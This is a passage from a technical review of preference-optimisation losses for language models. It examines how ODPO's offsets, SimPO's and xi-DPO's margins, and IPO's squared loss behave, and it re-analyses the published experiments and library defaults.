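Human ratings on a 7-point scale behave differently, because the smallest difference between two unequal whole-number scores is 1. The pair of summaries scored 5 and 4 gets an offset of 0, which is plain DPO, and the pair scored 7 and 2 gets 1.61. The maximum difference, 6, gives 1.79. No offset is negative, and the logarithm compresses the top of the scale. Going from a difference of 1 to 2 adds 0.69, but going from 5 to 6 adds only 0.18. (Amini and colleagues describe this offset as "the log difference" between the scores, which could also mean log 7 − log 2, or 1.25. The figures here follow their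 general formula.)

The units of the scores also matter more than they should. Multiplying every score by a constant c multiplies d by c, which adds α · log c to every offset. Converting a classifier's probabilities to percentages therefore adds 4.61α to every offset. If f were the identity, so that the offset was α times the raw difference, dividing α by 100 would undo the conversion. No choice of α can undo it when f is the logarithm, so the score difference at which offsets turn from negative to positive depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

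The released code, rycolab's *ODPO*, sets α to 1 by default, as in the experiments. But its example command for the sentiment task uses α = 0.5 with β = 0.7, which would halve every offset. The paper doesn't report this combination. Neither the paper nor the code's README mentions clipping negative offsets at zero. If the loss function did clip them, pairs with the same label would get the DPO loss, and near-ties would keep their full weight.

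### Why the softmax margin needs non-negative offsets

ODPO matches the older softmax-margin loss only when no offset is negative. Gimpel and Smith assign the correct output a cost of zero and wrong outputs a cost of zero or more. Their loss equals the ordinary log loss plus the logarithm of the average of exp(cost) over the model's predictions. Because no cost is negative, this extra term can't be negative, so the loss is never below the ordinary one. The extra term is also at least as large as the expected cost of the model's outputs, so reducing the loss limits that cost.

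In ODPO the offset takes the place of the loser's cost, so a negative offset would mean that choosing the loser has a lower cost than choosing the winner. For a pair with d = 0.5, the ODPO loss at Δ = 0 is 0.41, below DPO's 0.69, so the ODPO loss is no longer an upper bound on the DPO loss. The expected cost would also fall as the model moved probability from the winner to the loser, so a limit on that cost would give no useful information about errors.

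The equivalence thus covers the rated summaries but not the same-label pairs in the sentiment task. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes ODPO's offset as non-negative, but its example is the logarithm of the reward difference, which is negative when the difference is below 1.

### Positive film reviews

For the sentiment task, Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-Large, a model with under a billion parameters, on 25,000 IMDB film reviews. They then prompted it with the openings of reviews, sampled two continuations of each, and used the classifier's rewards to choose the preferred one. DPO used only the order of the two rewards, while ODPO also used the difference between them.

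They trained each method on 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs at 14 values of β between 0.1 and 5. They sampled twice from every trained model and measured the average probability of positive sentiment and the KL divergence from the starting model. They then compared the methods by their share of the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on both measures at once. ODPO's results made up 100%, 66% and 100% of the front at the three dataset sizes, respectively.

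These shares show which method was ahead but not by how much, and a front may contain only a few points. A comparison at β = 0.5 is more informative. The table gives means, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Pairs | Reward, DPO | Reward, ODPO | KL, DPO | KL, ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) | 0.76 (0.75–0.78) | 0.39 (0.37–0.40) | 0.35 (0.32–0.39) |
| 7,500 | 0.83 (0.82–0.84) | 0.87 (0.87–0.88) | 4.13 (3.42–5.27) | 3.09 (2.43–4.04) |
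| 10,000 | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) | 32.32 (27.57–36.68) | 18.73 (12.15–29.65) |

ODPO's reward was 3 or 4 points higher at every size, and the intervals for reward don't overlap. Its KL divergence was lower on average, but those intervals all overlap, so the reduction is less certain. SLiC, which has a fixed margin of 1, had a lower reward and a higher KL divergence than ODPO at every size, and its KL divergence was 209 with 10,000 pairs. That result is weak evidence about fixed versus graded margins, because SLiC also uses a hinge and has no reference model in its ranking loss.

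The table gives little support for Amini and colleagues' conclusion that ODPO helps most when preference pairs are scarce, since its lead in reward is 4 points with 5,000 pairs, 4 with 7,500 and 3 with 10,000. The KL column also shows that doubling the number of pairs raised DPO's KL divergence about eightyfold at the same β. More pairs usually mean more updates, so the models trained on 5,000 pairs had probably moved less from their starting point, and part of ODPO's advantage may be that it learns faster.

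### Less toxic continuations

ODPO's advantage on small datasets is clearest in the toxicity task. Amini and colleagues used GPT-Neo-2.7B and 10,000 prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3 from a public collection designed to provoke toxic text. They sampled two continuations per prompt, scored them with a hate-speech classifier, and again used the logarithm of the difference in scores as the offset. They tried six values of β from 0.05 to 0.5, having found that higher values did not reduce toxicity.

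With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity at any β, while ODPO cut it by almost half and produced every point on the Pareto front. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly matched ODPO, and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57%, possibly four of seven points.

The 1,000 extra pairs made a surprisingly large difference to DPO, since a dataset of 10,000 pairs is unlikely to contain much information that one of 9,000 lacks. It seems more likely that DPO was close to learning the task and needed somewhat more training. Amini and colleagues don't report trying other learning rates or more passes over the data, so a better-tuned DPO might have succeeded with 8,000 pairs.

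The starting weights may explain why DPO would be slower. The average toxicity probability of the models' continuations was below 0.1, so in most pairs both responses were probably harmless, with nearly equal scores. DPO gives such a pair a starting weight of 0.50, the same as a pair in which one response is abusive. ODPO gives it a starting weight of 0.02 if the scores differ by 0.02. ODPO would then learn almost entirely from pairs whose responses clearly differ in toxicity, while DPO also learns from thousands of pairs whose order is close to arbitrary.

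If this explanation is right, much of the gain might be possible without an offset, either by removing the near-ties and running ordinary DPO on the rest, or by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by a weight that grows with the score difference. Amini and colleagues tested neither alternative, so their results can't separate the benefit of requiring larger gaps from the benefit of ignoring uninformative pairs.

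The two classifier tasks also favour graded scores more than ordinary preference data would. The evaluation measures the same property that the classifier scored for training, and its scores have none of the disagreement found among human raters. ODPO had more precise information about the target than DPO did. ODPO is designed to use that information, but human grades are much noisier.

### Summaries rated by people

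Only the third experiment used human scores. Amini and colleagues started from a GPT-J-6B model already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts and trained it on summaries of 20,000 posts about relationships. They paired two summaries of the same post whenever one had a higher overall score than the other. Both methods used β = 0.5.

GPT-4 then compared human-written summaries of 100 other posts with the models' summaries, generated at five sampling temperatures. At temperature 0 a model always chooses the most likely next token, and higher temperatures make its choices more random. ODPO had the higher average win rate against the human summaries at all five temperatures, and Amini and colleagues report a significant difference at 0 and 0.5.

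The direct comparison is less favourable.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO's win rate over DPO | 51% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 57% |

With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Four of the five results are within one and a half standard errors of a tie. The fifth is 62%, but if the methods were equally good, at least one of five independent comparisons would reach 62% about one time in twenty. The average is 53.6%. At temperature 0, where ODPO did significantly better against the human summaries, GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries almost equally often.

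We would expect a small effect from these offsets. Pairs one point apart on the scale get exactly the DPO loss, and because equal scores never form a pair, the data contain no near-ties with strongly negative offsets. Any gain from ODPO here must therefore come from the larger offsets for clear preferences. This makes the experiment the best test of the idea that a strong preference should produce a wide gap, but it provides only weak evidence for that idea.

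None of the three tasks resembles general chat, now the main use of preference training. The sentiment and toxicity evaluations used 256 prompts each, the largest model had 6 billion parameters, and Amini and colleagues didn't run AlpacaEval or any other chat benchmark. ODPO took as long to train as DPO in every task, about 15 hours on two A100 GPUs for the summaries. The extra work is in obtaining the scores. Later work has tested score-based margins on chat data.

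### Other choices of f and α

Amini and colleagues tested the effect of the logarithm in the offset by repeating the sentiment experiment with 5,000 pairs and two other offsets, the raw difference between the rewards and the difference between their logarithms. They compared each version of ODPO with DPO across 14 values of β.

| Offset | ODPO's share of the Pareto front |
|---|---|
| log(r(w) − r(l)) | 100% |
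| r(w) − r(l) | 91% |
| log r(w) − log r(l) | 63% |

The log of the difference reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. The raw difference needed a KL of about 1 for the same reward, and the difference of logs was in between.

The raw difference is never negative, and it gives same-label pairs an offset between 0 and 0.5 and opposite-label pairs an offset between 1 and 2. The starting weights therefore range only from 0.50 to 0.88. A clear preference gets at most 1.8 times the weight of a near-tie, whereas with the logarithm of the difference it can get a hundred times the weight. The logarithm did better, which is consistent with the suggestion that the benefit comes largely from ignoring near-ties.

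The difference of logs can give a near-tie a very large offset. Suppose the classifier gives two reviews a 90% and a 99.9% probability of being negative. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.001, so the difference of logs is 4.6, even though the task is to generate positive reviews. Two positive reviews can differ by at most 0.29 by this measure. Training with this offset therefore puts heavy emphasis on ranking bad reviews, which may be why it gained least over DPO.

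All three offsets have a weakness when annotators disagree. The winner is always the response with the higher score, so if one rater scores two summaries 5 and 3 and another scores them 3 and 5, the two resulting pairs have opposite winners but the same offset, as they would with a fixed margin. R-DPO's offset changes sign between the two pairs, because the responses' lengths are the same whichever one wins. The two classifier tasks avoid the problem because a single classifier supplies all the scores.

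"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" tested seven values of α from 0 to 1, training on 7,500 pairs with β fixed at 0.5. Larger values could raise the reward but also increase the KL divergence. On the Pareto front, the results with the highest rewards had α = 1, and those with the lowest divergence had smaller values. A higher reward comes with a higher KL divergence on any Pareto front, so this pattern doesn't show that α = 1 gives a better trade-off than 0.5.

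The rise in KL also conflicts with the earlier table, which covers the same task with the same β and number of pairs. In that table, DPO, which is equivalent to α = 0, had an average KL of 4.13, and ODPO with α = 1 had 3.09. Both averages have wide intervals, and the α experiment sampled only twice from each model, so the effect of α on divergence remains uncertain. Rewards were highest at α = 1, the largest value Amini and colleagues tried, so a larger α might have raised them further.

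## A fixed margin on average token likelihood: SimPO

SimPO applies the same margin γ to every pair, so it needs only preference labels, not the quality score for every response that ODPO needs. It also drops the reference model and computes rewards from the average log-probability per token, so γ is on a different scale from the margins discussed so far.

### From log-ratios to averages

Meng and colleagues start from a mismatch between how DPO trains a model and how the model is used. DPO's implicit reward compares the trained model with the reference model, but only the trained model generates responses, and generation roughly favours text with a high average log-probability. They trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chat preferences, and found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had a lower average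 log-probability than the rejected one.

SimPO therefore uses the average itself, multiplied by a constant β, as the implicit reward:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. If g is the winner's average log-probability minus the loser's, the reward gap Δ is βg, and subtracting the margin gives

g = log π(w | x) / |w| − log π(l | x) / |l|

SimPO loss = −log σ(βg − γ), averaged over all pairs

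Suppose the winner has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −160, while the loser has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100. The model gives the loser a far higher total probability, largely because it is shorter. The per-token averages are −0.8 and −1.0, so the winner ranks higher by this measure, with g = 0.2. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the reward gap is 0.4 and the gradient weight is σ(1.6 − 0.4), or 0.77. The pair still gets a large weight in training even though the model already ranks it correctly.

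Averaging also changes the gradients. In DPO, a response with more tokens produces a larger update, so longer responses can dominate training. SimPO removes this effect by dividing each response's gradient by its length.

The SimPO loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, since β only scales the gap in average log-likelihood. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to retain what they know. They found a reasonably small KL divergence on held-out winning responses, but concede that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's writing degenerates. Dropping the reference model cut run time by roughly 20% and peak GPU memory by about 10%, compared with a standard DPO implementation on Llama-3-Base. DPO could match the memory saving by computing the reference probabilities in a separate step.

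### What γ means in token probabilities

A pair's gradient weight falls to 0.50 when g reaches γ/β, so γ/β is the lead in average log-probability that the loss requires. Its exponential is easier to interpret because it is the required ratio between the geometric means of the two responses' token probabilities. The table converts the settings that Meng and colleagues published. The last column gives the weight of a pair whose two responses have equal average log-probabilities.

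| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Required ratio | Weight at g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.95 |

If the losing response's typical token probability is 0.40, the winning response's must reach 0.89 under the Mistral-Base setting but only 0.45 under the Mistral-Instruct setting. For two responses of 200 tokens each, these per-token requirements add up to differences in total log-probability of 160 and 24, respectively, whereas the hinge loss in SLiC requires a difference of only 1.

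In the Mistral-Base setting, the winner cannot be 2.23 times as probable as a loser whose typical token probability is above 0.45, because no probability can exceed 1. The model can then reach the margin only by making the loser less likely, however good the loser is.

The value of γ alone is a poor measure of how demanding the margin is. The v0.2 setting has the largest γ in the table but requires a smaller ratio than Llama-3-Base, whose γ is 1. It starts from the same model as Llama-3-Instruct, but a stronger reward model chose the winners and losers. The required ratio fell from 1.75 for Llama-3-Instruct to 1.35 for v0.2, which suggests that new labels alone can change the best margin. However, β also quadrupled, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

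The ratio γ/β sets the required lead, and β sets how sharply the weight changes around it. With β = 2.5, a pair 0.1 short of the required lead has a weight of 0.56, and a pair 0.1 beyond it has a weight of 0.44. With β = 10, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Changing β with γ fixed changes both the required lead and the sharpness, so tuning γ/β and β makes more sense than tuning γ and β.

For the first four settings, Meng and colleagues searched six values of γ from 0.3 to 1.6 and two values of β. Mistral-Base did best with the highest γ (1.6) and Mistral-Instruct with the lowest (0.3), both outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that they recommend as generally good. A γ tuned for another model is therefore only a rough starting point, and they list the need to tune γ by hand among SimPO's limitations.

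### Defaults in training libraries

Libraries that implement SimPO use different values of γ. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, in the TRL training library's documentation, has a recipe for reproducing SimPO that sets γ to 0.55 times β, or 1.375, close to the 1.4 that Meng and colleagues list for Llama-3-Instruct. TRL's trainer for SimPO had quite different defaults in December 2024, according to Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*. PyTorch documents the defaults for its torchtune library, and ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm* documents those for ms-swift.

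| Library | β | γ | γ/β | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, SimPO recipe | 2.5 | 1.375 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| TRL, trainer defaults (2024) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 148 |
| torchtune defaults | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| ms-swift defaults | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |

The TRL trainer for SimPO also runs other losses, for which a β of 0.1 is reasonable. To switch to SimPO, Hugging Face tells users to change the loss type and turn off an extra term, but doesn't mention β in that passage. If users make only those changes, β stays at 0.1, and the winner's geometric mean token probability must be 148 times the loser's to meet the margin.

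No ordinary pair will come near that ratio, and the small β makes the weights almost uniform, much as in the unweighted version of DPO. For any g between −1 and 1, the weight stays between 0.60 and 0.65, so pairs the model ranks correctly count about as much in training as pairs it ranks wrongly. The trainer also makes three passes over the data by default, whereas Meng and colleagues generally got the best results with one.

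### Removing the margin or the length normalisation

Meng and colleagues removed one component of SimPO at a time on the two Mistral models. All figures are win rates in per cent.

| Version | Mistral-Base, length-controlled | Mistral-Base, raw | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, length-controlled | Mistral-Instruct, raw | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |
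| γ = 0 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| No length normalisation | 11.9 | 13.2 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 16.3 |

The margin clearly helped on Mistral-Base, where removing it lowered scores by 4.7 to 6.5 points. On Mistral-Instruct, scores fell by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the margin may have contributed nothing there. A small effect is unsurprising, because the tuned γ for that model was only 0.3, but this doesn't explain why Mistral-Base benefits from a large margin and Mistral-Instruct doesn't.

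Meng and colleagues also tested DPO with length normalisation, which combines averaged log-probabilities with the reference margin. On Mistral-Base, averaged log-probabilities gave a length-controlled win rate of 16.8% with no margin, 21.0% with the reference margin and 21.5% with SimPO's constant margin. These results fit the explanation in *RainbowPO* that γ replaces the reference margin. The Mistral-Instruct results don't, because the win rate was much lower with the reference margin (21.7%) than with no margin (30.9%) or a constant one (32.1%).

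Length normalisation had a larger effect than γ on both models. Without it, a short winner usually starts with a higher total log-probability than a long loser, so the pair has little weight. Pairs in which a long winner starts with a much lower total than the loser get most of the weight, so training mainly raises the probability of long text. Meng and colleagues found that models trained this way produced long, repetitive output. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.34 with it, and 0.59 for DPO.

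Length can't be the only cause of the damage, though. On AlpacaEval 2, removing the normalisation made Mistral-Base's responses about 25% longer, but Mistral-Instruct lost 13 points even though its responses became about 6% shorter. The scale of the rewards may be partly responsible. Total log-probabilities often differ by tens of units, and with a β of 2 or more, these differences push nearly every weight to 0 or 1 and make a γ of 1.6 negligible. Meng and colleagues don't mention choosing a smaller β for this test. The result shows that SimPO fails when we simply delete the division by length, but it doesn't show exactly how much the averaging contributes.

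### Raising γ

Meng and colleagues also trained models with a range of values for the margin γ in the Mistral-Base setup. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as γ increased. The length-controlled win rate rose at first and then fell, so the models with the highest reward accuracy did not generate the best responses.

A larger γ spread out the reward gaps and lowered the average log-probability of the winning responses, a decline that reward accuracy doesn't measure. The loss depends only on the difference between the average log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses, so a model can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the losing response's probability falls faster.

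Meng and colleagues suggest that a good γ balances representing the true rewards accurately against assigning sensible probabilities to text, but they don't test this. Given the sweep results, choosing γ by held-out reward accuracy would favour a value that is too large, so the choice has to be based on generated responses, which take much more work to evaluate.

### ξ-DPO and the margin as a ratio

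In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to replace this search with a calculation. They argue that β and γ are hard to tune because their effects depend on the dataset. To show this, they trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on low-gap data, where the two responses are close in quality, and on high-gap data, where they are further apart. The table gives win rates judged with GPT-4. The brackets show the required ratio of typical token probabilities, calculated from their settings.

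| Data | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 2 | 3.2% (20.1) | 46.9% (4.5) | 49.5% (1.6) |
| High-gap | 10 | 31.5% (1.8) | 30.7% (1.3) | 30.2% (1.1) |

Fan and colleagues conclude that training on low-gap data is far more sensitive to γ. However, they used a different β for each kind of data, so the loss required ratios of winner to loser token probability that hardly overlap between the two. The collapse to 3.2% happened at a required ratio of 20, which might well ruin a model on any data, and no run on high-gap data required a ratio of even 2.

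Their analysis of β has a similar weakness. They point out that a large β removes pairs with a comfortable lead from training. At g = 0.5 without a margin, the push on g is 0.38 with β = 5 but only 0.07 with β = 10. But this calculation leaves out γ. With the v0.2 setting of β = 10 and γ = 3, the push at the same g is 1.19. Much of the difficulty they describe comes from varying β while keeping γ fixed.

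Their method, ξ-DPO, removes β altogether. If a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities of the winner and loser, it divides their difference by the size of their sum:

q = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

Log-probabilities are never positive, so q always lies between −1 and 1, and any common factor such as β cancels. The loss then compares q with a target ξ:

ξ-DPO loss = LeakyReLU(ξ − q)², averaged over all pairs

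LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size. The loss therefore pushes q up towards ξ and almost stops pushing once q has passed it. During each update, the training code treats the denominator of q as a constant.

The pair from the earlier example, with averages of −0.8 and −1.0, has a q of 0.11. To reach a ξ of 0.35, the loser's average would have to be about 2.1 times as far below zero as the winner's. If the winner stayed at −0.8, the loser would need to fall to −1.66, making the winner's typical token about 2.4 times as probable as the loser's. For a winner at −0.2, the loser would need to reach only −0.42, making the winner's typical token 1.24 times as probable. So ξ is the same for every pair, but it is not a fixed margin in SimPO's sense, because the required gap between the averages is larger for text with low probability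 under the model and changes as training changes the probabilities.

To choose ξ, Fan and colleagues compute q for every training pair with the starting model and take the 95th percentile for low-gap data or the 99.9th for high-gap data. This requires one pass over the dataset and no trial training runs. The table compares the resulting AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in per cent, with SimPO's.

| Model | Percentile | ξ | SimPO, length-controlled | ξ-DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, raw | ξ-DPO, raw |
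|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 99.9th | 0.90 | 43.8 | 47.1 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 99.9th | 0.45 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | 95th | 0.35 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 95th | 0.28 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

The gains are consistent but modest. SimPO's length-controlled scores in this table differ by up to 1.9 points from those Meng and colleagues published. Against their figure for Mistral-Instruct, ξ-DPO's lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.1. Fan and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write database queries, which can be checked by running them. ξ-DPO reached 69.0% accuracy, and SimPO reached 68.7% with its original settings. This result is reassuring for ξ-DPO, but it gives little sign that SimPO needed careful tuning on this task.

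The weak point is the choice of percentile. Within the recommended range for each kind of data, the length-controlled win rate varied by about one point. With the percentile meant for the other kind of data, Mistral-Instruct's win rate fell from 33.2% to 29.3%. Llama-3-Instruct v0.2's fell from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the 24.0% it had scored before preference training, and its outputs became repetitive.

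A user therefore has to classify the dataset correctly, and can't do so from the distribution of q. Fan and colleagues report that the 95th percentile of q is 0.33 for the Llama-3-Instruct data, which they treat as high-gap, and 0.35 for the v0.2 data, which they treat as low-gap. The Mistral data also count as high-gap but have the lowest 95th percentile of the four datasets, 0.23. In practice, the classification depends on which reward model labelled the pairs. Fan and colleagues count data labelled by a strong reward model as low-gap because such a model can separate responses of similar quality. They don't say how strong it has to be, and data labelled by people have no reward model to assess.

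Fan and colleagues offer two further arguments for the ratio and the margin, but neither is strong. They plot the winners' reward rising and the losers' falling during ξ-DPO training, whereas both rewards fall with a related method. But if the plot uses the ratio rewards, each average divided by |a_w + a_l|, the two rewards always sum to −1, so one has to rise when the other falls, even if both responses are becoming less probable. They also trained Mistral-Instruct with SimPER, which has no margin, and got a length-controlled win rate of 24.3%, compared with 33.2% for ξ-DPO. Since SimPO lost only 1.2 points on the same model when its margin was removed, most of that difference probably has another cause.

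The ξ-DPO paper's test of LeakyReLU is more informative. Without LeakyReLU, the squared loss also pulls q back down whenever it exceeds ξ, and the length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 dropped from 57.5% to 21.7%. Replacing LeakyReLU with a function that stops pushing q entirely once it reaches ξ gave 57.2%. For ξ-DPO at least, the squared loss worked well only when it didn't penalise pairs for exceeding the margin.

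## A regression target for the gap: IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) reduces the gap whenever it exceeds the target, and ξ-DPO performed better without this behaviour. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO as a remedy for overfitting. Its argument starts with how DPO behaves when all annotators agree.

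### When one response always wins

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B every time. Under Bradley–Terry, A wins with probability 1 only if its reward exceeds B's by an infinite amount. The exact solution of the RLHF problem multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so an infinite difference leaves B with a probability of zero. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β doesn't change this, because an infinite difference divided by any finite β is still infinite.

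The penalty weakens well before that point. Bradley–Terry turns a win probability p into a reward difference of log(p / (1 − p)), which rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the difference, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Azar and colleagues doubt that the second improvement deserves as much reward as the first.

Small datasets create the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people would choose A over B, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. When they do, DPO's optimum gives B a probability of zero, even though a fifth of people prefer it.

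Standard RLHF has the same optimum in theory. Azar and colleagues suggest that it overfits less in practice because the reward model never fits the labels perfectly, so its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this accidental protection. Azar and colleagues offer no experiment to support this explanation. DPO's gaps also stay finite in any real training run, so the argument is about what training moves toward and how much the result depends on stopping early.

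### From win probabilities to a squared loss

Azar and colleagues begin with a general objective, ΨPO:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is sampled from the model being trained, and y′ from μ, the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. τ corresponds to β, and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, the first term is the average of r(y) − r(y′). The average of r(y′) is a constant, so the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO.

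The trouble comes from the log-odds having no upper limit. IPO replaces it with the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which never exceeds 1 when q is a probability. The model now has to win as often as possible against responses from μ while paying for its distance from the reference. If v(y) is the average probability that y beats a response from μ, the solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(v(y) / τ) / Z

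Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the ratio between two responses' probabilities by at most exp(1/τ).

The remaining steps turn this solution into a loss. Let ρ again be the reward gap before scaling, now the log-ratio of y minus that of y′. At the solution, Z cancels and ρ equals (v(y) − v(y′)) / τ for every pair. We could therefore train by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, except that we don't know the win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can stand in for them. With I = 1 if the annotator preferred y and I = 0 otherwise, the loss

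E[(ρ − I/τ)²]

differs from the one with the true win rates only by a constant. The substitution works because ρ is one term for y minus the same term for y′, and the labels for y average out to v(y) over many opponents. It also needs both responses to be independent draws from μ. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's doesn't meet this condition.

Each labelled pair enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the winner first, I = 1. With the loser first, I = 0 and ρ changes sign. Averaging the two gives

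½(ρ − 1/τ)² + ½ρ² = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

and dropping the constant leaves

IPO loss = (ρ − 1/(2τ))², averaged over all pairs

where ρ is now the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, used an equivalent form in their code, which amounts to τρ² − ρ. This form shows the two forces in the loss, a constant push to widen the gap and a penalty that grows with its square.

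### A finite gap at every level of agreement

Suppose the label names A over B with probability p, and let ρ be A's log-ratio minus B's. The expected loss is

p · (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p) · (ρ + 1/(2τ))²

and setting its slope to zero gives

ρ = (2p − 1) / (2τ)

Multiplying by τ puts this on the scale of the reward gap Δ, where the best gap is p − ½ for IPO and log(p / (1 − p)) for DPO.

| Probability that the label names A | Best Δ, DPO | Best Δ, IPO |
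|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 |

When τ and β are equal, IPO's gap is at most about a quarter of DPO's, so the IPO model stays much closer to the reference. This fits the summarisation sweeps described earlier, in which the squared loss worked best at a lower β than the logistic loss.

Azar and colleagues consider two responses, a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5, and annotators who always prefer the first. If a response counts as winning half its comparisons with itself, the first has a win rate of 3/4 and the second 1/4. IPO's optimal policy therefore gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy gives it a probability of 1 at all three values of τ.

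The same bound can look too cautious when the reference model is less balanced. If the reference gives the preferred response a probability of only 0.01, IPO raises it to 0.60 at τ = 0.1 but only to 0.016 at τ = 1. At τ = 1, the model still almost never writes the response that everyone prefers. A strong KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to the reference, but the result depends heavily on the choice of τ.

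### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a short fixed list of options without a prompt. In the first two experiments, the policy was three adjustable numbers, one for each of the options a, b and c. They trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

The first dataset contained three preferences: a over b, b over c, and a over c. DPO produced a policy that always chose a, at every τ tested. IPO's policy still sometimes chose b or c when τ was large. Minimizing the IPO loss by hand for a uniform reference gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1.

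No policy can make all three gaps equal IPO's target of 1/(2τ), because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when the two smaller gaps are two-thirds of the target and the gap between a and c is four-thirds of it. Overlapping pairs thus give IPO some information about how strongly one response is preferred to another, which it can't get from a dataset where each response appears in only one pair.

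The other two experiments are harder to accept as printed. In one, the dataset held one win for a over b, one for b over a, and no comparisons involving c. Azar and colleagues report that DPO ignored the reference policy at every τ, while IPO lowered c's probability gradually. But both losses depend only on the ratio of a's probability to b's, so neither can push c's probability up or down. The result would make sense if c had appeared in the data and lost, since DPO drives the probability of a response that has never won towards zero.

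The last experiment used four responses with known win probabilities. The first three form a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first, which beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth.

DPO's loss shouldn't give that answer if every pair is equally common. This check is original to this report. At the loss's minimum, the average of σ(r_i − r_j) over opponents j equals response i's average win rate. That average rises with r_i, so a response with a higher win rate always gets a higher reward, just as in IPO. The fourth response's win rate is 69% and the first's is 50%, so with a uniform reference both methods should prefer the fourth. Unfinished training or a misprint in the table might explain the difference.

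The first experiment mostly checks the algebra numerically. Azar and colleagues call their experiments "sufficient to prove" that IPO learns better from sampled preferences. That claim is too strong, because the experiments use problems with only three or four options and no language model.

### A ceiling as well as a floor

Unlike the logistic loss with a margin, IPO's loss also penalizes gaps above its target. At τ = 0.1 the target for ρ is 5, so the loss pushes ρ down from 8 as strongly as it pushes ρ up from 2. By contrast, DPO with β = 0.1 would still widen the gap at ρ = 8, with a gradient weight of 0.31.

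Whether the ceiling helps depends on why the gap is large. If the model has memorised one annotator's doubtful judgement, reducing the gap is useful. But if the losing response is abusive and the model has learned from other examples to avoid abuse, IPO makes the abusive response more likely relative to the winner. An ODPO offset would leave the gap unchanged or widen it.

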